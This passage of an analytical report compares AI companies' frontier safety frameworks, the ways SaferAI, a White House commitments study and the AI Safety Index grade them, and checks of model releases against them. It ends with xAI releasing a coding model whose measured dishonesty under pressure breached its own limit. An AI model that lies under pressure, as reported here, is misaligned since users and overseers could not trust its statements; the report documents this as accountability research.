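GovAI states that "many companies" based their frameworks on Anthropic's, which is plausible, but it gives no examples. It worries that companies that borrowed Anthropic's promises might also follow it in weakening them. Companies openly acknowledge rivals less often than the resemblance between their frameworks would suggest. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google acknowledges outside influence by crediting "the broader conversation" about such frameworks, but does not identify any text it copied.

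METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks offers better evidence, because it prints the companies' wording side by side. Eleven of the twelve cover biological or chemical weapons, and most of the detailed thresholds address both a novice who makes a known weapon and an expert who makes a new one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Magic, G42 and Microsoft all use some version of this pairing. OpenAI's and Microsoft's frameworks match more closely. Both grade risks as "high" and "critical", and at the critical level both describe a model that helps an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat". The two companies are unlikely to have chosen that phrase independently. However, METR prints only the current versions, so its comparison doesn't show which company used the words first, or whether both took them from somewhere else.

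The same comparison suggests that companies have not copied a rival's document wholesale. Only seven frameworks include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, and only six cover automated AI research. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, but sets no capability thresholds. Magic and xAI rely on benchmark scores, unlike most of the others. Companies also do not seem to pick out one another's best ideas. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score three times the current median.

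Since 2025 the law has become a stronger influence. For example, several passages in Meta's 2026 framework closely match METR's templates, but in its notes METR traces most of those passages to legislation or the EU Code.

| Meta's 2026 framework | METR's templates | Likely common source |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews the framework every twelve months, or sooner if its adequacy or the company's adherence has suffered | Same triggers, in nearly the same words | EU Code, and SB 53 for the yearly review |
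| Gives whistleblowers regular updates on their report and the steps taken | Same, at least monthly | SB 53 |
| Publishes a justification with each change to the framework | Same, within 30 days | SB 53 |
| Leaves nuclear weapons out for now, because materials are a tighter bottleneck than knowledge | Same argument | Neither law |
| In tests of AI agents, provides good supporting software, prepares the model to use tools and checks transcripts for easily fixed failures | Same three steps, in the lighter template | METR's testing advice or common practice |

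The review clause is the closest match, which is curious because Meta did not sign the EU Code. Meta's lawyers may still have used the Code's wording, since the underlying AI Act applies to Meta. They could also have found the same words in METR's template, and the clause itself doesn't show which source they used. SB 53 adequately explains the passages on whistleblowers and justifications without any copying from METR.

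The rows on nuclear weapons and agent tests suggest copying more strongly, because no legal duty explains them. But the nuclear argument is common among specialists, and Anthropic had dropped nuclear risks from its own policy two months before Meta's revision. Any competent evaluator might also write down the same agent-testing steps. Meta seems to have borrowed from its rivals too. It now publishes "preparedness reports" and plans a "model spec", terms that resemble OpenAI's, and the new title of its framework includes Anthropic's word "scaling".

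METR also copies from companies. In the November version of its template, it lists the company documents it drew on, including OpenAI's framework and a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. So if a developer's next framework resembles METR's template, it may just resemble what Anthropic and OpenAI had already published.

The clearest evidence of METR's direct influence comes from G42, which announced the launch of its framework in February 2025 (Cabral, 2025, *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern*). G42 says on its website that it built the framework with METR and SaferAI, and in its press release it credits both with helping to shape the governance and safeguards. But METR gave this advice two months before it released the full template. G42's promise of yearly external reviews resembles the audit in METR's lighter template.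 That template cites work from December 2024, so it can't be much older than G42's framework, and METR's staff may have given G42 the same advice that they wrote into the template.

No company appears to have adopted the templates, but this is weak evidence that none has borrowed from them. The licence does not require credit, and a company that copied a few paragraphs would have little reason to say so. Finding such copying would require comparing each new framework with METR's dated versions, starting with passages that cannot be traced to the EU Code or SB 53.

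## Grading the texts of safety frameworks

Companies don't follow a common template, so anyone who wants to grade their frameworks needs an outside standard. The grader turns that standard into a checklist, looks for a passage in the framework that addresses each item, scores the passage and adds up the scores. The total measures the content gap but not the compliance gap, because the grader examines only the document, not what the company did.

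SaferAI, whose own proposed framework draws on aviation and nuclear power, has assessed the texts of safety frameworks in the most detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and five SaferAI colleagues graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

### How SaferAI graded twelve companies

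The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for and how it thinks they would unfold. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts and which test results would show that it had reached that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who oversees the decision-makers.

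For each company and criterion, the graders chose one of seven marks: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. Zero means the framework never mentions the matter, and 50 means it covers the matter decently but with important gaps. The graders published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 marks. They ignored system cards and research papers. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, had counted all public documents, which risked favouring companies that publish a lot.

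| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
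| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best mark on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

These marks belong to the texts of 2025. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all replaced theirs since.

Nearly all the companies share some gaps. Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed. The median mark for measures against losing control of a model was 6 per cent. No company promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

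The study's most hopeful claim is that a company could score 54 per cent, three times the median, by making only promises that its competitors have already made. Stelling and colleagues calculated this score, shown in the last row of the table, by taking the best mark any company had earned on each criterion and combining these marks using the usual weights. This imaginary company would have G42's risk committee, Amazon's security measures, Meta's risk modelling and Anthropic's testing schedule.

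That figure is probably a little high, because taking the best of twelve marks favours marks that were too generous. Some of the promises were also easy to make. Sixteen of the 65 top marks went to companies outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta), and the graders acknowledge that such companies may feel less pressure to carry out what they write. Naver, for instance, scored 90 per cent for promising to repeat its tests every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold.

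### One mark, from wording to score

One of the 65 criteria is whether a company defines its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, for every danger it covers. The company can express this as a number of deaths, an amount of damage, or a description of a scenario.

Amazon's framework states no risk tolerance, but it sets capability thresholds, which it describes as abilities that "could cause severe public safety risks". A model crosses the weapons threshold if it would let someone without expertise reliably make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. SaferAI's graders treated these thresholds as an implicit tolerance and gave Amazon 25 per cent. Meta got 75 per cent for listing the outcomes it must prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI got 50 per cent because it gave figures for misuse (more than a hundred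 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but none for loss of control. Google, which referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it, got 10 per cent.

Amazon's 25 per cent has little effect on its overall score once the weights are applied. Two companion criteria require probabilities, and Amazon gives none, so its average for stating a tolerance is 8 per cent. A zero for how it chose the tolerance lowers this to 7 per cent. That result makes up 35 per cent of the risk analysis dimension, which is a quarter of the total, so the original mark contributes about 0.6 points to Amazon's overall score of 18. A passage as specific as Meta's would gain Amazon about 1.2 points.

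Amazon's mark also depends on treating a capability threshold as a statement of risk tolerance, which a reasonable person could dispute. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, not how much harm a company will accept, so a stricter grader could have given Amazon nothing.

### Earlier attempts

The first grading took place before the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, when Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues checked companies' statements about their safety policies against 42 practices from the UK government's *Emerging processes*. They had very little to grade because most companies had no safety framework.

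*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria, each graded from A to F. Credibility and robustness concern whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company is likely to follow it, which depends on whether it has the money and skills, whether anyone monitors the work, and whether the product team can overrule the safety staff. Transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders could judge both. Experts could give the grades in a survey or after a structured discussion, or auditors with access to confidential information could give them.

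The three researchers illustrated their rubric with invented frameworks and graded no real ones. They also advised against a single overall grade, because high grades on other criteria should not make up for a failure on credibility.

SaferAI's checklist has since replaced the rubric in practice. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported SaferAI's first ratings on the 65 criteria, published in July 2025. The criteria cover things a reader can find in a framework's text, which makes the marks easier to verify. But the checklist leaves out feasibility almost entirely, so a company earns the same mark for a promise whether or not it has the staff and technology to keep it. SaferAI also publishes a single total score, which the rubric's designers had warned against.

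### Aviation and nuclear power as the yardstick

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international risk standards, but gives no scores. The standards are chiefly ISO 31000, which any organisation can use, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI.

Safety standards and AI companies' frameworks describe much the same routine. Senior people take responsibility, staff analyse the risks and compare the results with criteria set in advance, and the company then adds safeguards and reviews the system periodically. But the standards call for a procedure to find new dangers, while most frameworks start from a short fixed list. The standards also define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The frameworks set levels of capability instead and rarely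 mention probability or severity, so a reader cannot tell whether a company's weapons threshold and its AI research threshold represent similar amounts of risk.

The frameworks are ahead of general risk standards in other ways. Some call for early tests that take few resources to decide when a deeper assessment is necessary, attacks on safeguards by outsiders, or the release of models in stages. The standards rarely include any of this. ISO also reviews its standards only every five years, while Anthropic revised its policy eight times in under three.

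Established industries often put numbers on acceptable risk. US aviation allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that British nuclear power treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

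Aircraft engineers can work to such a limit because they know what an aircraft is for and have long records of how its parts fail. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, and nobody has data on AI catastrophes, so a developer that had to write down a probability today would be guessing. All twelve companies scored zero on stating a fully numerical tolerance, probably as much because the science doesn't exist yet as because they made too little effort. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and suggest the same explanation for why even the best scores in risk analysis were low.

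The low governance marks are harder to excuse. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, and a company can appoint them without new research. But a framework's text can still mislead readers about a company's governance. Amazon, Meta and Nvidia each scored zero on internal audit because their frameworks give internal auditors no role, though companies of that size almost certainly employ them.

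SaferAI marks companies down for judging a model's risk against what rivals have released. Older industries are more lenient on this point. European transport regulators accept a similar comparison, requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing one. The comparison is riskier in AI because each new release changes the baseline.

### Weights and graders

SaferAI defined the ideal, set the weights and gave the marks. It had also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. SaferAI discloses this in the study, but the result would be more convincing if it came from another group. The Oxford comparison with international standards is not fully independent support either, since three of its authors work at SaferAI.

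The weights reflect SaferAI's view of what matters, and they produce some odd results. Covering the main risks in the research literature is worth 5 per cent of the total, and a policy of halting work when safeguards fall short is worth 3.25 per cent. Anthropic earned half marks for its pause commitment, so deleting that commitment alone would have lowered its total by only 1.6 points, even though many critics regard the pause as the central part of the policy.

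Without the governance dimension, OpenAI would lead with 33 per cent to Anthropic's 29, and G42 would drop from third to fifth. Anthropic and OpenAI would still hold the top two places, and Magic, Naver and Cohere would still be at the bottom. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose framework grades use similar criteria, also puts Anthropic first and OpenAI second.

One SaferAI researcher marked three of the dimensions and another marked governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team discussed the marks until little disagreement remained. This makes the marks more consistent, but it doesn't show how often people working separately would choose the same one. The line between "partially addressed" (25 per cent) and "moderately addressed" (50 per cent) is blurry, and a difference of one step can change the ranking. OpenAI would have overtaken Anthropic if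 it had earned 75 instead of 50 per cent for explaining which risks it leaves out.

The graders also seem to have been inconsistent in applying their rule that discretionary language scores lower than a firm commitment. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", and its policy on halting got the same 50 per cent as Anthropic's commitment to pause training. Readers can spot such cases only because SaferAI published its reasoning.

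### Why vague promises cannot be checked

An outsider can check a promise only if some possible conduct would break it. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies, so waiting a month would have broken the promise. In the August version it wrote "we may notify", which it could comply with even if it never notified anyone.

Words of degree cause a similar problem. Google's second framework set a threshold for models that speed up AI research "substantially" and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The third version keeps the word but drops the figure, and compares progress with "historical rates". If a model made research two and a half times faster, outsiders could argue under the older text that Google had crossed its threshold. Google could now reply that the speed-up was not substantial, or measure from different years,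 and nobody could prove it wrong.

Other wording delays the decision or makes it depend on what other companies do. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic committed to "develop plans" for auditing its security, which a company can do just by drafting a plan. Meta's 2025 framework applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a critic would have had to test rival products before accusing Meta of a breach.

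A simple count of breaches makes the companies that promise least look better than they are, and it means little without the number of promises that each company could have broken. Anthropic's tests counted as three days late in 2024 only because its policy had set a three-month interval. A company that promised "regular" testing could have waited a year without a recorded breach. California's SB 53 fines developers for failing to follow their own frameworks, which gives lawyers another reason to prefer "may" to a firm commitment.

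The usual defence of loose wording is Karnofsky's worry that precise promises become outdated, and METR's fivefold change to its own threshold suggests the worry has some merit. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a document whose main purpose is to help a company learn.

A company can make a precise promise, change it later and publish its reasons, as Anthropic did at length when it dropped its pause commitment. Readers can then see the change and debate whether it was justified. If the promise uses a vague word such as "substantially", the standard can weaken without anyone editing the text. The main drawback of precision is that staff may have to meet a requirement they no longer believe in until the text is revised. Independent auditors could reduce this problem by checking a company's detailed internal rules while the public text stays general, and SaferAI gives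 some credit for such audits.

### Do better texts go with better conduct?

Nobody has properly tested whether companies with higher text scores also do better in practice, and SaferAI leaves the question to future research. A rough check is possible for eight of the twelve companies, because *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) recorded which companies reported safety evaluations. The five that reported them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) have an average text score of 25 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the three that did not (Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia).

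There may be a modest connection between a framework's grade and the company's practice, but eight companies and one kind of behaviour are weak evidence. Publishing test results is also much more like writing a good policy than delaying a profitable model would be. A company with a large safety staff will probably do more of both, whatever the exact wording of its framework.

There is also evidence on the other side. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a system card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The version of the framework it published the following month scored 75 per cent for reporting risks to the public. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) saw a "persistent gap" between frameworks and practice across the industry. The chemical industry's Responsible Care codes would probably have done well on a checklist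 too, but they did not speed up the progress of the programme's members.

A low score is more informative than a high one. It means that the company has made few promises anyone could hold it to, however well it behaves. A high score means that the company has made such promises, but doesn't show whether it keeps them.

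## Scoring companies on what they disclose

Two projects look beyond safety frameworks to what companies publish about their own conduct in system cards, research papers, policies and blog posts. One checks sixteen companies against the promises they made to the White House. The other, the AI Safety Index, grades nine developers on safety as a whole. In both, a company that takes a precaution without disclosing it often gets the same score as one that doesn't take it.

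### Sixteen companies and eight promises

Eight more companies joined the original seven signatories of the White House commitments in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, divides the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it.

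Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, making 480 decisions each. They counted only what a company had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. A company got one point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise.

The two scorers disagreed on 117 of the 480 decisions. All four researchers then settled these by discussion. Agreement of 76 per cent is not especially high for yes-or-no questions, since two people answering at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments. For instance, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children", but nobody had written down what would count.

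The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), and Apple came last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

The figures for model weights depend on how one treats Palantir, a software company that, as far as the researchers know, does not develop leading models. Their detailed table gives Palantir full marks by default because it has no such weights to protect, which makes the average 23 per cent, with ten companies at zero. The headline figures, an average of 17 per cent with eleven companies at zero, count Palantir as a failure. Leaving it out seems more sensible and gives an average of 18 per cent.

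Eight companies, including Anthropic, also received all four points for watermarking (marking AI-made content so that people can identify it) by default, because their main models don't produce sound or images. Without those four indicators, Anthropic would have 20 points out of 26, or 77 per cent, level with Google.

### How Apple scored 13 per cent

Apple scored four points out of thirty, or 13.3 per cent. It earned them for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, describing what its models can do, and publishing research on safety and on privacy.

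For twelve of the other 26 indicators, the scorers found something relevant but judged it insufficient. For example, Apple wrote that it had attacked its own models to find weaknesses, but did not name the risks it had tested for. It also ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws, but it did not cover AI systems.

Wang and colleagues give the same explanation for each of the remaining fourteen: "No relevant evidence found." The fourteen include detecting insider threats and limiting which staff can reach the model weights. If Apple had done all fourteen without disclosing it, its real record would be 18 out of 30, or 60 per cent, enough for seventh place instead of last. Apple had also signed only five months before the cut-off date, while every other company had had at least fifteen months.

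Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and it accounts for seven of the thirty indicators. Apple met one of those seven, so it clearly fell short of that commitment. The other 23 indicators fall under commitments that did not require publication, so Apple did not obviously owe anyone that information.

On public reporting alone, the average score is 64 per cent, compared with 50 per cent on everything else. Anthropic is the only company with full marks, and OpenAI drops from first place to a tie for sixth because it did not adequately report its model's limitations or appropriate uses.

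Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may keep its promises without publishing the evidence. They defend their method by arguing that the commitments were public and that companies say they support transparency. They add that at least one company disclosed something on each of the three indicators for weight security, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves. Both arguments are good reasons for companies to publish more, but they don't show that a company that discloses nothing has failed to act.

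Awarded points can also be misleading. Anthropic got credit for detecting insider threats because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicates that it has a programme for this, so the researchers were again scoring the text of a framework. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They had decided to credit helpful steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them.

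The researchers rejected some of the companies' claims. Meta argued that it met the commitment to share information by publishing details of its models' abilities and limits, but the scorers wanted evidence that it shared more than it told the public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty but got no point for it because it didn't specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

An alternative is to ask companies directly. In 2024 MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories how they had carried out the commitments, and six replied. That December the Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, asked Amazon for a statement on its progress. A reply can fill a gap in the public record, but the company still decides what to include.

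### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, bases its AI Safety Index on public documents, press reports and a survey of the companies it scores. It published the Summer 2026 edition in July, and its home page still listed that edition as current in early December. The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Existential safety concerns a company's plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

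Staff at the institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They had no fixed weights, so each reviewer decided which indicators mattered most. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

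| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | −0.24 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | −0.11 | No |
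| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | – | No |

The best grade for existential safety was a D+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. In risk assessment, the three leading companies each got a C+. Reviewers credited them with real testing programmes but found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the model the institute examined, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

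The institute uses journalism and court cases as well as company documents, so a developer can't control its grade just by choosing what to publish. xAI got an F for current harms after reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of children. Wang and colleagues would have ignored those reports because xAI did not publish them.

### Six months of change

OpenAI's letter grade dropped between the two editions because its score fell by 0.03, just enough to cross the boundary at 2.3. The institute lists the new score as a C in its table but still as a C+ in its text. A change that small is not meaningful, especially since the institute had added two indicators on current harms, one on serious incidents and one on military use, and a new reviewer had joined the panel.

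The larger falls are harder to dismiss, but they may partly reflect a lack of disclosure. xAI failed to return the survey for the first time since the first edition. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had already given it an F for current harms, so that grade could not fall further. Most of its decline came in governance, which fell from D to F, and information sharing, which fell from C to D. Both grades depend heavily on what a company discloses, so they can't show whether xAI became less careful or only less forthcoming.

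Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. Reviewers also credited it with more testing and with starting to engage with the risks of advanced AI. The rise reflects at least some improvement in conduct, although most of the evidence for that comes from Meta.

### Pause commitments and public rhetoric

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what rivals do. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel worries that if every company relaxes its rules whenever a competitor has weaker ones, all of them will end up only as careful as the least careful company.

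The disclosure problem doesn't affect this finding, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. Yet the finding had surprisingly little effect on the grades. Anthropic's mark for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− in the same edition that criticised its retreat. Reviewers liked the framework's detailed definitions, its threshold and risk tiers, and its promises of outside review, which apparently outweighed the loss of the pause. That loss also tended to have little effect on SaferAI's checklist score, because the pause made up so little of the total.

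Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026 that they supported having the option to slow down or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support a pause. The institute objects that each offer depends on well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. None of the companies specified what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

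Reviewers also saw a gap between what company leaders say and what their companies do. They contrasted Hassabis's public concern about AI with Google's conduct in politics, which one reviewer called "largely uncooperative on policy". They criticised OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53, for reversing its position on an Illinois bill within a month, and for its connection to the political fund Leading the Future. Elon Musk had personally supported an earlier California safety bill, but his company xAI stayed largely silent on policy.

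These are reasonable grounds for distrusting speeches, but they are not compliance gaps. Hassabis's statements of concern did not commit Google to support any particular law. A company can also oppose a bill because it thinks the bill is badly written, though this defence gets weaker if the company finds fault with every bill. The institute concludes that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to safety practice, but its evidence on lobbying supports this more for statements about regulation than for promises about testing or safeguards.

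### Whether the institute's campaigns affect the grades

The institute wants governments to regulate AI much more strictly. When it released the Winter 2025 edition, its president, Max Tegmark, complained that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants" (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Several of its reviewers hold similar views. Russell, for example, called in the Winter release for companies to prove that the annual risk of losing control of AI is no more than one in a hundred million.

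Two of the 37 indicators reward companies for cooperating with the institute. One is whether a company answered its survey, and the other is whether the company endorsed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The institute lists this statement among its own projects. Z.ai's chief executive signed it, but only a handful of staff at the three leading companies did.

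Both indicators belong to the information sharing domain, which has ten indicators. If the reviewers weighted the ten equally, a company that went from F to A+ on both would gain 0.86 points in that domain and about 0.14 overall. This could reorder companies that are nearly tied, such as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but it could not change the order of the top four. Z.ai is the only company that both answered the survey and had its chief executive sign the statement, and it got a D for information sharing, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which did neither.

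The survey probably matters more as evidence for the rest of the index. The five companies that answered it hold the top five places and average 1.83, while the four that did not answer average 0.58. The survey may not have caused this difference, since companies with better practices may be more willing to answer. But if a developer doesn't answer the institute's questions, the reviewers have less they can give it credit for.

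The institute's outlook also shapes its choice of domains. Existential safety makes up a sixth of the grade, although the institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover it. Including this domain lowers the grades but does not change the order of the top four companies. Without it, Anthropic would score about 2.9, a B−. The low grades affect publicity because they produce headlines like Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026).

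Readers can't check how consistently the seven reviewers applied their standards, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published a justification for every score. The institute's summary suggests some inconsistency. Reviewers explicitly counted military work only against Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google and Meta had, like Anthropic, dropped earlier bans on military use. Anthropic still got the highest grade for current harms.

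### What silence shows

A score based on disclosure depends on both how much a company does and how much of that it reveals. A developer that carries out 90 per cent of its commitments, but publishes evidence for only half of those it carries out, would score 45 per cent. A rival that carries out only 60 per cent, but publishes evidence for all of those, would score 60 per cent and rank above it.

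A company's silence about a safety measure is still some evidence that it hasn't taken the measure. Announcing one is usually easy and earns the company credit, so a company that has taken one will probably mention it. This reasoning works well for a partnership with a children's charity but badly for security, where a company may have good reason to hide its defences.

Wang and colleagues gave zero to companies that published nothing about protecting model weights, while the institute chose not to assess that protection because companies so rarely disclose it. Neither approach measures how hard it would be to steal a model, and under the institute's approach a company with terrible security loses no points.

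The institute's reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had published almost nothing about protecting whistleblowers, and there were no reports of retaliation at any of them. Some reviewers saw little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported incidents. But there might also be no reports because employees are too frightened to speak.

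Disclosure can count against a company. OpenAI revealed that outside testers finished some of their work only after its own staff were already using the model widely. Reviewers criticised this, but no other company disclosed how its outside testing was timed relative to internal use, so the others may do the same or worse. OpenAI also admitted in the survey that it has no written requirement to notify governments about serious incidents. If candour lowers their grades, companies may answer fewer questions next time.

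Positive answers are also hard to check. Anthropic reported in the survey that it had fully implemented most of the policies and safeguards in its safety framework. The institute says it cannot verify such claims and has to assume official reports are truthful, which it calls "a significant limitation". Readers of the chemical industry's self-assessments had the same difficulty. SB 53 may make some published claims more trustworthy because it penalises materially false statements.

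The institute lists other weaknesses in its index. Its benchmarks probably understate the harm AI already does, since they miss effects such as self-harm linked to chatbots. Reviewers can learn little from documents about safety culture, meaning whether staff take the rules seriously when nobody is watching. The reviewers' backgrounds also inevitably affect their judgement.

When a company has promised to publish something and hasn't, a scorer can call that a compliance gap without knowing the company's internal practices. By June 2026, for example, Mistral and Z.ai had still not published the safety frameworks they promised at the Seoul summit.

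### Comparing the two rankings

Only four companies appear in both projects, and the two rankings nearly agree.

| Company | White House score | White House score without the commitment on society's challenges | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 85% | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 89% | 2.66 |
| Google | 77% | 78% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 67% | 1.32 |

This is weak confirmation because, with only four companies, two random rankings would be identical or differ only by swapping two adjacent companies one time in six. Both projects also rely on many of the same kinds of company documents, so a company that writes well about its safety work will tend to do well in both.

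OpenAI leads Anthropic by one point in the White House study because of the eighth commitment, under which companies promised to help with problems such as cancer and climate change and to educate workers and the public. OpenAI earned two of the three points available, for working with a health company on cancer care and for training teachers, while Anthropic earned none. Without this commitment, which has little to do with whether a model is dangerous, Anthropic would come first in both rankings.

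Meta does much worse in the AI Safety Index, where its score is half of Anthropic's. Some of the difference may reflect the seventeen months between the two cut-off dates, but the methods also differ. Wang and colleagues gave a full point for any step that met a minimum standard, while the institute's reviewers could judge how good the work was and use evidence that Meta would rather not publicise. In the White House study, Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups. A reviewer for the AI Safety Index called the company "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding against it.

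## Model releases compared with the rules then in force

A more direct way to find compliance gaps is to pick one model, look up the version of the framework in force at its release, and check whether the company followed it. Frameworks are dated and companies publish system cards with their models, so outsiders can check at least some promises this way. Critics have done so for releases by xAI, Google and OpenAI between August 2025 and September 2026.

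Most of the accusations come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns on the conduct of AI companies and lists alleged violations on a dashboard called Watchtower. Its staff compare a company's policy with what the company published when it launched a model, and sometimes ask the company to comment. Gallagher's article, which describes several of the cases, is the Midas Project's own account. The group tends to describe the rules as a little stricter than they are, so the exact wording of the rules matters in every case below.

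### xAI's limit on dishonesty

In its *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) set a single numerical limit for the risk of losing control of a model. It required deployed systems to have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a public test of whether a model lies under pressure. Testers ask a question neutrally to find out what the model believes, then ask again in a situation that pushes it to lie. xAI's dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

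Six days later xAI reported a rate of 71.9 per cent for a new coding model. Its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) acknowledged that this was worse than the rate for its earlier model Grok 4. The card suggested that safety training was partly to blame, because it taught the model to answer any question that did not show clear harmful intent. xAI released the model anyway and did not mention the limit. It reasoned that people would use the model for coding and not widely as a general assistant, so the result raised no serious concerns for now.

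In *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, Drew credits another watchdog, AI Lab Watch, with spotting the violation. Gallagher later made the same accusation on behalf of the Midas Project.

xAI's stated reason for the release does not fit its rule, which applied to "system deployment" and made no exception for coding models. xAI also wrote in the model card that customers could use Grok Code Fast 1 as a general-purpose chat model. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a bigger risk with a coding agent, which takes actions, than with a chatbot.

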